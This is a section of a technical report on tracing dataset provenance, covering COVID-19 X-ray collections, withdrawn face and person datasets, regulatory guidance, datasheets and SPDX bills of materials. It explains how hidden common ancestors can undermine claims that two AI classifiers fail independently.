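2. Cohen, Morrison and Dao (2020), in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, gather images from public sources and release them on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to *COVID-19 Screening Using Residual Attention Network an Artificial Intelligence Approach* (2020), they scraped images from Radiopaedia and SIRM.
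3. The team behind *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* (2020) takes 134 COVID-19 X-rays from Cohen's collection and adds others, including 60 from journal articles and 32 from Radiopaedia. The result becomes the COVID-19 Radiography Database on Kaggle.
4. The makers of another collection, COVIDx, merge five datasets. One is Cohen's collection and another is the set of COVID-19 cases in the Radiography Database.

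An X-ray from Cohen's collection can therefore enter COVIDx twice, once directly and once through Kaggle. To prevent duplicates, the Kaggle team added only images that Cohen's collection did not list, and the COVIDx team removed images that had the same source address. Even so, *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) found two suspiciously similar records in COVIDx, for patients 150 and COVID-00003a. They almost certainly describe the same man, since both list a 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1 °C and a six-day history of fever, and their notes begin with the same words.

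Other collections branch off from the same sources. *COVID-19 Screening Using Residual Attention Network* uses a set of 239 images, half of them from Cohen's collection. *Convolutional Sparse Support Estimator Based Covid-19 Recognition from X-ray Images* (2020) introduces a collection called QaTa-Cov19, and *COVID-CXNet* (2020) has one with 780 images of COVID-19 patients. Their makers credit these sources, among others:

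| Collection | Sources of COVID-19 images | Sources of other chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 239-image set | Cohen's collection | "Mooney et al." |
| QaTa-Cov19 | SIRM, Radiopaedia, "Chest Imaging (Spain) at thread reader", articles, news sites | "Kaggle chest X-ray database" |
| COVID-CXNet | SIRM, Radiopaedia, Eurorad, Figure 1, Cohen's collection, a Spanish radiologist's Twitter thread | Radiopaedia, tuberculosis datasets |

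Suppose a hospital wants to check two classifiers against each other, one trained on the 239-image set and one on QaTa-Cov19. The file for the 239-image classifier lists only the two repositories that its makers downloaded from, Cohen and Mooney. The file for the QaTa-Cov19 classifier lists SIRM, Radiopaedia, the Spanish thread and Kaggle. No name appears in both files, so a reader could easily conclude that the training data was separate.

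But Cohen's images came from SIRM and Radiopaedia. And as Roberts and colleagues explain, the "Mooney" dataset is really a Kaggle copy of a dataset that Kermany and colleagues had published in 2018. It is almost certainly the Kaggle database that QaTa-Cov19 used as well. Both entries in the first classifier's file therefore lead back to sources in the second's. (The Spanish thread probably has two names as well, since a thread reader is a service that reformats Twitter threads.)

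Two datasets can draw on the same source without sharing images, because each team makes its own selection. The 239-image set includes 120 X-rays from Cohen's collection, and the Radiography Database includes 134. The Kaggle team counted 250 COVID-19 X-rays in Cohen's collection at the time. Two selections of these sizes from the same 250 images must share at least 4, and would share about 64 if chosen at random. The collection grew during 2020, so the actual overlap could be smaller.

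The datasets' documentation is often too sparse for this kind of tracing. Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues identified more than a hundred public COVID-19 X-ray datasets in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias* (2021), but only nine met their criteria for properly assessing the risk of bias. Most of the datasets used in 201 journal papers were not among the nine. The criteria were about bias, so even one of the nine could have an undocumented source dataset.

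Repackaging also occurs outside the rush of 2020. *DIPBox* (2026) searched for near-identical samples in eight datasets whose descriptions did not mention any earlier dataset. The researchers suspect that one, uploaded later than the others, consists of samples from existing datasets, even though its license forbids derivatives. *Dataset Collections* (2026) reports widespread reuse among public datasets of three-dimensional medical scans and proposes a standard set of provenance fields for collections that combine them.

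### From shared images to shared failures

Two classifiers trained on images from the same source can fail in the same way, as the Kermany dataset shows. Sixteen of the 61 papers used it as a source of patients without COVID-19, and many did not mention that all of its patients were children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. Roberts and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on this combination may simply learn to tell children from adults.

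Two classifiers that learned this would probably both diagnose COVID-19 in an adult with bacterial pneumonia, even if they had different architectures and their COVID-19 images came from different hospitals. There is about a 24% chance that two papers picked at random from the 32 with public data both used the Kermany dataset.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that systems built like those of 2020 owed most of their performance to shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the data but are unrelated to the disease. One cause was that the COVID-19 images and the other images came from separate datasets. Roberts and colleagues describe an experiment in which a classifier could tell which dataset an X-ray came from even with the lungs removed from the image. The same shortcuts can work in an external test set, so good results there do not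 rule them out.

Researchers who reuse a dataset usually reuse its labels too. In 27 of the 32 papers with public data, Roberts and colleagues could not judge how reliable the diagnoses were, because the papers used diagnoses taken directly from the datasets' makers. If a hospital wrongly recorded a patient as having COVID-19, every collection that copied that patient's images probably copied the mistake.

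Repackaged datasets can also spoil a test of two channels. Suppose that classifiers A and B each misread 10% of new patients, and that both misread the same 4%. Suppose also that neither ever misreads an image from its own training set (real classifiers sometimes do, so this exaggerates the effect). The results for 1,000 test patients then depend on where the test images came from:

| Test images | A wrong | B wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong, if independent | Coincident-failure ratio |
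|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new | 100 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 400 new, 600 from both training sets | 40 | 40 | 16 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 500 from A's training set, 500 from B's | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

With 600 familiar images, the measured joint failure rate is less than half the true rate, although the coincident-failure ratio goes up. With 500 images from each training set, the test shows no joint failures, because each image was in at least one classifier's training set. One classifier would appear to succeed whenever the other failed, even though the two are strongly dependent. An assessor could accidentally run such a test by using a Frankenstein dataset made from both training sets.

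### DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M

Derivatives of a dataset can remain in circulation after its creators withdraw it, as DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M show. DukeMTMC contains video footage from Duke University's campus, which its creators released in 2016 to test systems that follow people from one camera to another. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contains about 10 million photographs of supposed celebrities, many of whom were fairly ordinary citizens. The creators took both datasets down in 2019 after criticism over privacy and the datasets' use by companies with ties to mass surveillance.

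Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied what happened next. They read 946 papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M, a third collection called Labeled Faces in the Wild, or derivatives of these. They count as a derivative any dataset that reuses the images or adds annotations, and any model trained on the data. They found that researchers were still using both withdrawn datasets in 2020, mostly through derivatives:

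| How sampled papers from 2020 used the data | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derived dataset | 72 | 17 |
| Pretrained model | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

The sample covers about a fifth of the papers that Peng and colleagues collected for these two datasets, so the total number of uses is in the hundreds. Some of the research may have begun before the withdrawal. Peng and colleagues think their counts are too low, because nobody has a systematic way to find all the derivatives of a dataset.

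Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets with its images were still available for download. The more popular one, DukeMTMC-ReID, accounts for 63 of the 73 uses. Its makers cropped images of individual people from the footage, using the original's bounding boxes and annotations. Two teams that trained on different DukeMTMC derivatives could therefore share labels as well as images.

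The connection is even harder to detect when developers start from pretrained models. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, including versions of FaceNet and ArcFace, two well-known face recognition models. Suppose one channel's developers start from one of these FaceNet models and the other's start from one of the ArcFace models. The two channels have different designs, and neither team has ever downloaded a face dataset from Microsoft. Both teams could truthfully list all their own training data and have no entries in common, even though both channels were built on models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

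The derivatives varied in what they documented about the original. DukeMTMC's license requires anyone who shares a derivative to credit the original and keep the ban on commercial use. All four derived datasets that Peng and colleagues checked had kept the ban. For MS-Celeb-1M, four of seven derived datasets had a similar restriction, but only three of the 21 model repositories did, and nine repositories had no license at all. Microsoft's license did not allow people to distribute derivatives. These figures are only a rough guide to provenance, since a repository can drop the license and still name the dataset.

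When the creators took down the two websites, the official copies of the licenses disappeared too. DukeMTMC's license remained available in the repositories of its derivatives, but Peng and colleagues found Microsoft's only in a web archive.

### Why comparing names fails

People usually repackage a dataset for ordinary reasons, such as cropping the images, removing bad labels or putting everything into one format, but information about the origin tends to get lost. Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM, which can record details such as the scanner's manufacturer. Roberts and colleagues found that most images in the public COVID-19 repositories were compressed files in other formats, without this information. Patients also get new numbers, as in COVIDx, so the old ones no longer show that two records belong to the same patient.

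Credit often goes to whoever supplied the latest copy. Kermany and colleagues collected the X-rays of children, but many papers credit Mooney, who put them on Kaggle. Someone who repackages the data from one of these papers is likely to repeat the wrong name.

A derivative dataset's name is an unreliable guide to its source. "DukeMTMC-ReID" is easy to connect with DukeMTMC, but one derivative of MS-Celeb-1M is called Universe. Another is called Racial Faces in the Wild, which sounds like a version of Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs from Yahoo News. An assessor who relied on names would connect it with the wrong dataset. Five of the derivatives that Peng and colleagues examined have no name.

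The same name can also refer to different data. One paper in the study claims to use DukeMTMC and cites the original, but the numbers of people and images it reports match DukeMTMC-ReID exactly. Seven papers mention a "cleaned" version of MS-Celeb-1M without specifying which of several versions they used. Even a correctly named dataset may have changed since the developers downloaded it, so Roberts and colleagues recommend recording the version or date, or keeping a copy.

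None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues studied had a permanent identifier of the kind that journal articles have. They checked whether 60 papers told readers where to get the data, and only six did. For 42 of 446 papers, they could not tell which dataset the paper used, or whether it used one at all. If an assessor faced the same odds with two channels that each relied on five datasets, the chance of identifying all ten would be about 37%, assuming that the difficulties are independent. Those ten are only the datasets that the developers used directly, so the assessor would still have to trace where they came from.

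An assessor therefore has to trace each dataset back to the people who made its images and labels, and compare those sources. Comparing the images can recover some links missing from the records, but it does not reveal shared labelers or labeling guidelines.

### What medical regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers of AI medical devices for more information than most of these research papers provide. In January 2025 it published a 67-page draft guidance that covers a device's whole life cycle, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. Among other things, the draft recommends what developers should include when they apply to market a device. They should describe:

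- how they collected the data and from which sources and clinical sites
- how they established the reference standard, meaning the diagnosis or measurement that counts as correct
- who annotated the data, and what training and instructions the annotators received
- how they kept the test data separate from the data used for development.

In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators issued joint principles calling for test data that is independent of the training data. They listed patients, data acquisition and sites as possible sources of dependence.

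These questions are useful, but the answers are only as reliable as the developer's knowledge. Gueguim Kana and his co-authors believed their test data was external, so they could have filled in a form about the separation of training and test data in good faith and still given the wrong answer.

The guidance was still a draft in December 2025, according to Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA in 2025* (2025). An FDA list of planned publications puts the final version on its "B-list", for guidance the agency intends to publish if resources permit. Neither document shows whether the FDA has since finalized it. FDA guidance is not binding, whether draft or final, but developers have good reason to follow it.

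In March 2026, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes technical standards, published a specification on the same subject, *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (IEC PAS 63621). It covers data from planning and collection to disposal. Manufacturers must keep data traceable "as appropriate", taking into account its provenance, the identification of samples and the version of each dataset, but a manufacturer who skips this step has to document a justification.

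The specification also introduces the term "data of unknown provenance" for existing data "for which adequate records of the collecting process are not available". It gives the example of data whose source, date of creation, metadata or validity nobody can confirm. Many of the COVID-19 X-rays would qualify. The label is more useful to an assessor than a blank entry because it marks where there could be an unrecorded common ancestor.

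Like the FDA's draft, the specification separates training from testing. Manufacturers have to plan how to divide their data into training, tuning and verification sets, and must keep the data for formal verification separate from the rest. Like the independence property in ISO/PAS 8800, this separation protects a single device's test result but does not ensure that two devices are independent of each other. The specification's definitions, principles and description of the data management process do not call for manufacturers to compare their data with the data behind another device.

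If a clinic used two manufacturers' classifiers to check each other, neither manufacturer would have to document that both classifiers were trained on the same public X-rays. An assessor could find this out by comparing the manufacturers' documents, but only if the manufacturers had traced the X-rays back further than the website they downloaded them from.

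## Datasheets and dataset cards: what they ask and what gets filled in

An assessor tracing a dataset further back than its download page usually depends on what its makers wrote down. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard documents for recording this information. The best known is the datasheet, in which a dataset's makers answer set questions about its origin, contents and use. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the name from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. They refined the questions for about two years, with advice from lawyers and from product teams at two large American technology companies, and published the final version in 2021. Google's data cards and the dataset cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, have a similar purpose.

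### The questions in a datasheet

Suppose an assessor has two datasheets, one for each channel's training data, and wants to know whether the two datasets share sources, labelers or a labeling guideline. The final version has 50 questions, and each of its seven sections also leaves room for other comments. These are the questions most likely to help:

| Question (shortened) | What a good answer gives the assessor | What may still be missing |
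|---|---|---|
| Who created the dataset, and on whose behalf? | The team and its employer or client | Contractors who did the labeling |
| Is it a sample from a larger set? If so, which one? | The name of the parent dataset | Where the parent dataset came from |
| Is it self-contained, or does it rely on external resources? | Other datasets that users still need | Datasets whose contents the makers copied |
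| How did the makers acquire the data? Did they infer any of it from other data? | Whether a model guessed some of the values | Which model it was |
| Who was involved in collecting it, and how much did they earn? | The kind of people, such as students or contractors | Their names, and people who only labeled |
| Did anyone preprocess, clean or label the data? | A description of the labeling | The labelers and their instructions |
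| Is the software for these steps available? | The labeling tool | The data behind the tool, if it is a trained model |

Datasheet questions are most useful for finding shared sources. If Mooney's Kaggle copy of the children's X-rays had come with a datasheet, the question about whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set would have been a natural place to name Kermany and colleagues as the source.

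The questions about labeling are much less useful. Gebru and colleagues do not ask who labeled the data or which instructions the labelers followed. A careful team could include both when describing the labeling, and could count the labelers among the people who collected the data. But a team could also acceptably answer "contractors drew a box around every pedestrian", whether or not its guideline told the contractors to skip anyone with less than a fifth of the body in view.

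Each datasheet also covers only one dataset, so the assessor needs further datasheets for any older collection or labeling model behind it.

### Two example datasheets

Gebru and colleagues tried out their questions on two datasets that other people had made. They chose these two largely because the documentation was exemplary, which made many of the answers easy to find.

One was Labeled Faces in the Wild, the collection of news photographs that Peng and colleagues also studied. Its datasheet appears in an earlier version of *Datasheets for Datasets*. The photographs came from an older collection called Faces in the Wild, so any other dataset with images from that collection shares an ancestor with this one. The answer to the question about external resources is "The dataset is self-contained", which is correct, because the makers copied the images and users no longer need the older collection.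 The answer about a larger set doesn't name the older collection either. The name appears only later, in the answers about collection methods, sampling and preprocessing, so an assessor who compared just the two most promising answers would miss the connection.

The datasheet describes the software much more precisely than the people. The makers found the faces with the Viola-Jones detector, and the datasheet gives the software library, its version, the name of the classifier file and the settings. Gebru and colleagues add that the dataset has few faces in side view because of this detector. Another face dataset made with the same detector probably has the same gap, even if its photographs came from somewhere else, and an assessor could find this out by comparing the two datasheets. But the datasheet identifies the person who removed false detections and took the names from the photo captions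 only as "an operator", so an assessor couldn't tell from it whether the same person worked on another dataset.

The second example, which is still in the final version, is a set of 2,000 movie reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee of Cornell University sorted into positive and negative. *Datasheets for Datasets* gives the exact source, the IMDb archive of a particular newsgroup. A program searched each review for the reviewer's own star rating and used a fixed rule to turn it into a label. On a five-star scale, four or more stars meant positive and two or fewer meant negative, and the makers discarded everything in between. Because the datasheet includes this rule, an assessor could compare it with the rule behind another dataset. The labelers are also traceable, which is unusual, because they are the reviewers and the raw data contains their names.

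In six other answers in the same datasheet, Gebru and colleagues write that the information is unknown to them. They did not know, for example, who collected the reviews, when or how. This wording is more useful than a blank because it records a gap and leaves open the possibility that Pang and Lee know the answer, so an assessor could ask them. (In the earlier version, such answers were just "Unknown".) Still, Gebru and colleagues could not find out who collected the data even for a dataset with exemplary documentation.

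### Skipped questions

Gebru and colleagues tell dataset makers to skip questions that do not apply. For example, makers who did no preprocessing, cleaning or labeling may skip the remaining questions about those steps. Even the makers may not know all the answers, so Gebru and colleagues recommend answering as many questions as possible rather than giving up on the datasheet.

This is sensible advice for getting people to write datasheets at all, but it makes a skipped question as ambiguous as any other blank entry, so the assessor has to use the open-world reading. The earlier version of *Datasheets for Datasets* points out that a datasheet could accidentally reveal proprietary information, so companies may also leave answers out on purpose.

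A stricter form can avoid much of this ambiguity. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) includes a form for describing datasets in research papers, with an explicit yes or no required for whether each entry applies. One entry, for example, covers constructed languages such as Klingon or Esperanto. Anyone who answers yes must add a justification and the place in the paper where the information appears, such as "Section 5.1". Unknown languages have a separate entry. If a form for safety-critical datasets treated labelers this way, an assessor could distinguish "nobody labeled this by hand" from "we don't know who did".

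### Data Cards

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a more structured document developed at Google. Over two years, the researchers worked with 12 teams on 22 Data Cards and arrived at a template with 31 themes. These include the original upstream sources of the data, how people labeled it, and how the makers settled disagreements. The last explicitly includes the instructions to labelers, which Gebru and colleagues leave out.

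The template is also better for tracing sources. Dataset makers mark how they obtained the data, with options that include "Taken from other existing datasets" and "Unknown", and give a name, link and collection date for each source. If a source contains data from other sources, the template calls for a breakdown. With that breakdown, an assessor could have connected the 239-image set of COVID-19 X-rays with QaTa-Cov19 by name.

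An assessor can compare the names and links in two cards. A shared link is good evidence of a common ancestor, although different links don't rule one out.

Pushkarna and colleagues watched more than 18 people create and maintain Data Cards and found habits that make the cards less reliable. Many authors started from the finished card of a similar dataset instead of the empty template. This saved work, but it carried over any errors in the old card, along with answers that were wrong for the new dataset. Authors also deleted questions that seemed irrelevant and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer.

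These habits could mislead an assessor in either direction. Suppose two pedestrian datasets have cards adapted from the same older card, and neither author updated the name of the labeling contractor. The cards would match even if the two teams had hired different contractors, and the assessor would waste some time. It would be worse if both teams now used the same contractor but only one card were out of date, because the cards would name different contractors. "N/A" is riskier than a blank because it suggests there was nothing to report.

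Writing a card can also reveal a labeling rule that few people knew about. One Google team had labeled 100,000 boxes around people, in 30,000 images, by perceived gender and age. The card showed that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". Internal reviewers couldn't tell whether this was acceptable, which led to a discussion of the criteria for choosing "unknown". Many people were too small to judge, since 30% of the boxes covered less than 1% of the image. If the labelers of two datasets both mark small figures "unknown", systems trained on those datasets could both perform poorly on distant people, so an assessor would want to know the criteria used for each.

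Both teams in the case studies wrote their cards after finishing the datasets, which made the cards seem like a lot of extra work. One card took about 20 hours. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend writing the card while making the dataset. They also found that cards for older versions of a dataset were harder to write, often because people no longer remembered what had happened.

### CrowdWorkSheets

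*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the people who label data. Its 25 questions are for teams that hire crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms. Dataset makers describe how they selected the annotators and turned individual answers into final labels. They also name the platform and supply the exact instructions the annotators received.

Díaz and colleagues argue that crowdworkers are not interchangeable, and some of the research they review is relevant to independence claims. In one study, two groups labeled Twitter images to detect pathways to violence among gang-involved young people in Chicago. One group had ties to the community, the other was made up of social work graduate students trained for the task, and their labels differed significantly. Another study found that medical experts were more likely than other people to report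 that a text expressed a medical relationship when it did not, because they already knew the relationship was real.

The study of medical experts shows a limit of comparing labelers' names. If experts labeled the training data for both of a hospital's text-reading systems, the systems could learn the same mistake even if no expert worked on both datasets. An assessor would also have to ask what kind of people the labelers were, and CrowdWorkSheets are good for this.

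The instructions are the most useful identifier in a CrowdWorkSheet. An assessor can compare two sets of instructions, and long identical passages almost certainly have a common origin. Shorter overlaps can matter too. Díaz and colleagues illustrate their questions with an imaginary team that gets 20,000 tweets labeled for toxicity. For consistency with earlier research, the team adopts an existing definition of a toxic comment, "rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". A second team could adopt this definition for the same reason but write the rest of its instructions from scratch. The definition would then be a common ancestor of both datasets, although most of the wording of their instructions would differ.

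Individual annotators are harder to match across datasets. Díaz and colleagues ask for aggregate statistics about the annotators, and warn dataset makers not to make individuals identifiable by accident. This protects the annotators' privacy, but two datasets could have similar statistics and no annotators in common, or different statistics and many annotators in common.

The platform's name can help an assessor judge whether two datasets share annotators, but how much it helps depends on the platform's size. Suppose two datasets each had 100 annotators, picked at random from the same platform. If the platform has 10,000 workers, the datasets will share about one annotator on average. If it has 500, they will share about 20. A shared platform is therefore weak evidence of shared annotators if the platform is huge, but fairly strong evidence if it is a small company that specializes in street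 scenes. A platform could count the shared annotators for an assessor without revealing any names, though none of the 25 questions calls for such a count.

### How much dataset makers fill in

Researchers have audited dataset documentation mainly on Hugging Face, which provides a template for its dataset cards. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) examined all 6,758 datasets on the site on July 4, 2022. Only 1,925, or 28%, had a card with anything in it.

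Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 321 cards and compared them with the 19 subsections of the template. Only 12% of the cards had information about the annotators, 18% about the source of the data, and 21% about the curators, who collect and clean the data. Authors described the dataset in general terms much more often, and 68% of the entries in that part of the template had at least some content.

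If an assessor picked two datasets at random from the site, the chance that both had a card with information about annotators would be about 0.1%. But developers don't pick datasets at random, and the ones they use most tend to be better documented.

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, measured this on March 16, 2023, when the site had 24,065 datasets. The share with a non-empty card had barely changed, at 31%, but these datasets accounted for 95% of all downloads. Among the 100 most popular cards, 86% had content in all five main sections of the template, compared with only 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

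Oreamuno and colleagues had also compared the more and less popular halves of their sample, and found no significant difference for dataset cards. Both results could be right, because 82 datasets account for 80% of downloads, so even the more popular half of a random sample would be mostly datasets that few people use.

A section can be filled in without identifying the labelers. Yang and colleagues used a program that looked for the template's headings and checked whether any text followed. The template puts the annotation process, the tools and the annotators under a single heading, so a sentence about the tool would count as content. They also found that popular and unpopular cards alike contained little about how the dataset was created, which is the part that covers sources and annotation.

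Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, compared four websites. The study first appeared in 2023, so its data is older than the date suggests. They took 25 popular datasets from each site and checked which of a list of facts a reader could find on the page where the data was available. The table gives the percentage of datasets for which the page had each kind of information:

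| Information on the page | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the makers acquired the data | 52% | 60% | 64% | 36% | 53% |
| Who collected it | 16% | 12% | 0% | 4% | 8% |
| When they collected it | 4% | 48% | 12% | 12% | 19% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labeled it | 32% | 24% | 56% | 44% | 39% |
| Who sampled, cleaned or labeled it | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

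On Hugging Face, more pages had information about who processed the data than about how they processed it. Rondina and colleagues attribute this to the dataset card, which encourages authors to add tags that give some indication of who did the work. Such a tag may rule out certain possibilities, but it is unlikely to show whether two datasets had the same labelers.

Authors tended to supply information when the website had a place for it. Every OpenML and UCI page in the sample included license details. Links to papers or systems that used the data appeared on 92% of the Hugging Face pages and all of the UCI pages, but on none from Kaggle or OpenML. Authors would therefore probably supply much more information about labeling if websites added fields for the labeling company and the guideline.

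Dataset versions would still be a problem, because none of the 100 pages explained how the maintainers handled older ones, and only 9% had a permanent identifier.

These audits probably make the situation look worse than it is in one respect, because Rondina and colleagues considered only the download page, and the paper that introduced a dataset may contain much more about its labeling. All the figures are also more than three years old. Rondina and colleagues note that the number of datasets on Hugging Face had grown almost tenfold since they collected their data, so many current datasets there are newer than the audits.

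It is also unclear how far the results apply to safety-critical systems, whose developers often train on private data. A carmaker may keep detailed records of its labeling contractors because it has to pay them, but it may have nobody responsible for linking those records to a particular version of a training set.

### What datasheets are for

Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets to help dataset makers reflect on their choices and to give dataset users enough information to pick a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it. They also hoped to help policy makers, journalists and the people whose data ends up in a dataset. Datasheets were not designed for comparing two systems, and most of these readers care more about what kind of people did the labeling and how much they earned than about whether the same people also labeled something else.

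Similarly, the datasheet for a capacitor describes every capacitor of that model. An engineer who wants to know whether two circuit boards contain capacitors from the same faulty batch also needs the batch numbers, which the datasheet is not meant to include.

Gebru and colleagues reworded their datasheet questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they oppose automating the process because they want people to think about what they write. This makes the answers more informative, which suits the original purpose of datasheets. But the answers are harder to compare than those in machine-readable formats, because two teams can describe the same contractor or source in quite different words.

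Pushkarna and colleagues want readers to be able to compare Data Cards, mainly to choose between datasets. The consistency that allows this would also help an assessor who is looking for a common ancestor.

None of these documents has to stay as it is. Gebru and colleagues expect organizations to adapt their questions, and a developer who plans to make an independence claim could add a few:

- Which recordings, datasets and pretrained models went into this dataset, and in which versions?
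- Which company employed the labelers, and which code number does it use for each of them?
- Which version of which labeling guideline did they follow, and where is a copy?
- Is each of these answers complete? If not, is the missing information unknown or confidential?

Companies may not want to publish their contractors' names or their guidelines, but an independence claim doesn't require publication. An assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement could compare the answers for both channels. If different companies built the channels, both would have to agree to this, and a labeling contractor that worked for both might have to release each from a promise of secrecy.

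## Bills of materials and pipeline records that software can search

People write datasheets and Data Cards for other people to read. A reader comparing two of them has to suspect that "our annotation partner" in one and "a vendor in Nairobi" in the other are the same company. If both documents instead linked their datasets to an identifier for that company, a computer could find the match.

The software starts at channel A and follows the links to everything that went directly into it, such as its training sets and any pretrained model. It does the same for each of those items until it runs out of links. It then repeats the search from channel B and lists the items found both times, which are the common ancestors. The assessor still has to decide which of them matter, because almost any two channels share things like the Python programming language, which is unlikely to make both of them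 miss the same pedestrian.

Developers can declare the links in an inventory, or software can log them during a run of the pipeline, the series of programs that turns raw data into a trained model.

### Datasets and models in SPDX 3.0

A bill of materials was originally a manufacturer's list of parts. Software companies keep similar lists so they know which products are affected when somebody finds a security hole in a component. A data bill of materials lists the datasets and other inputs that went into a model.

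SPDX is an open format from the Linux Foundation that can describe software and, since version 3.0, datasets and AI models. That version also changed the format's full name from Software Package Data Exchange to System Package Data Exchange. The full text is available as a draft international standard, ISO's *Information technology — SPDX® Specification V3.0* (2026).

Every dataset in SPDX 3.0 must have a name, a type (such as image or text), a purpose, a download location, the dates when it was built and released, and exactly one originator. Optional fields cover the dataset's size, the sensors and their calibration, known biases, and how the makers collected and preprocessed the data. The collection and preprocessing fields are free text.

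Separate entries called relationships link one item to others. SPDX's *RelationshipType* defines "trainedOn" for the data a model learned from and "testedOn" for the data used to test it. A search should distinguish the two, because shared training data can cause joint failures, while shared test data mostly affects their measurement. More general types, such as "descendantOf", can link a dataset to an older one.

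In simplified form, the record for a made-up detector could look like this:

```
model     detector-B
dataset   street-scenes-4
            originatedBy: Example Motors
            dataCollectionProcess: "Filmed in Lyon and Turin.
              Contractors drew boxes following our pedestrian rules."

detector-B        trainedOn      street-scenes-4    [complete]
street-scenes-4   descendantOf   NoAssertionElement
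```

In SPDX, a completeness statement declares whether a list is exhaustive. Its value is "complete" if the list is known to be exhaustive, "incomplete" if it is known not to be, and "noAssertion" if the creator makes no claim either way. Here, "complete" means that detector B learned from no dataset other than street-scenes-4, so an assessor who trusts the creator can use the closed-world reading for this one link.

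The statement doesn't list the sources of street-scenes-4, which could still contain images from an older dataset. It may not cover pretrained models either. If the developers of detector B started from a pretrained network, they might reasonably leave out the images that network had learned from.

The last line of the record uses a placeholder for unknown information. Under the specification, creators should use it when they have looked for the answer and not found it, have not looked, or are deliberately withholding it. The placeholder doesn't show which of these applies, but an assessor would want to respond differently to each, for instance by searching elsewhere, asking the developers to look, or offering to sign a confidentiality agreement. If street-scenes-4 had no parent dataset, the developers could say so with a different placeholder, NoneElement.

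Completeness statements also apply in only one direction. If a record links an old dataset to two newer ones with "ancestorOf" and marks the link as complete, the old dataset has no other descendants, but the newer ones may well have other parents. To rule out other parents, the developers have to start from each newer dataset and mark its "descendantOf" link as complete.

All of these links are optional. SPDX groups its fields into profiles for different subjects, and SPDX's *Dataset* sets out what a record needs, beyond the mandatory fields, to conform to the dataset profile. The profile requires only two links for each dataset, one to its declared license and one to the license that the record's creator concluded applies to it. The AI profile requires the same two links for models. A bill of materials for a detector can therefore conform to the AI profile without naming any training data.

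### Facts that end up in free text

In the example, the labeling company and the guideline appear only in a sentence about data collection. SPDX 3.0 has no field for either one. The table shows where a developer could put the facts that matter most for an independence claim:

| Fact | Place in SPDX 3.0 | Can software match it between two records? |
|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | "trainedOn" link | Yes, if both records identify the dataset in the same way |
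| Parent dataset | "descendantOf" link, or free text | Only if both developers used links |
| Pretrained model | General link such as "descendantOf" or "dependsOn", or free text about training | Only if both developers used links |
| Labeling tool | "usesTool" link, or free text | Only if both developers used links |
| Labeling guideline and its version | "hasSpecification" link to the document, or free text | Only if both developers used links |
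| Labeling company | Free text, unless it is the dataset's one originator | Rarely |

The gaps reflect what people wanted from the format. For example, the AI profile has a field for the energy used to fine-tune a model, but no relationship specifically for recording which model the developers fine-tuned.

Developers can work around some of this. SPDX's profile for software builds, unlike its dataset and AI profiles, requires links to the inputs, the outputs and whoever started the build. A developer could treat a labeling job as a build, with the images and the guideline as inputs, the labels as the output, and the labeling company as the party that ran it. This stretches the definition, since SPDX describes a build as turning software inputs into software artifacts. It would help only if the developers of both channels did it the same way.

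Identifiers are another obstacle because each creator makes up their own, so two records can refer to the same public dataset by different identifiers. SPDX lets a record point to an item in somebody else's record, which avoids the problem if developers use it. Otherwise the search has to rely on the download location or on an optional hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but removing one image from a dataset changes the dataset's hash completely.

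New tools can fill in part of a record automatically. SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) describes Pitloom, which extracts metadata from Python projects and common AI model formats. This saves work and avoids typing errors, but a tool can't extract a labeling company's name from a model file that doesn't contain it.

### SPDX 3.1 and the ISO standard

In December 2024, SPDX (2024) published version 3.0.1, which corrects minor errors in 3.0. Version 3.1 may bring larger changes. SPDX (2026) announced the first release candidate for 3.1 on January 26, 2026, and warned that some features could still change before the final version. As of October 12, the project's news page had no further announcement about 3.1.

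According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the SPDX 3.1 candidate adds profiles for safety, hardware, services, supply chains and operations, updates the AI and dataset profiles, and increases the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. The safety profile is supposed to help companies automate their documentation for standards such as ISO 26262. If it works as planned, one searchable record could contain both an independence claim and the lineage of the two channels.

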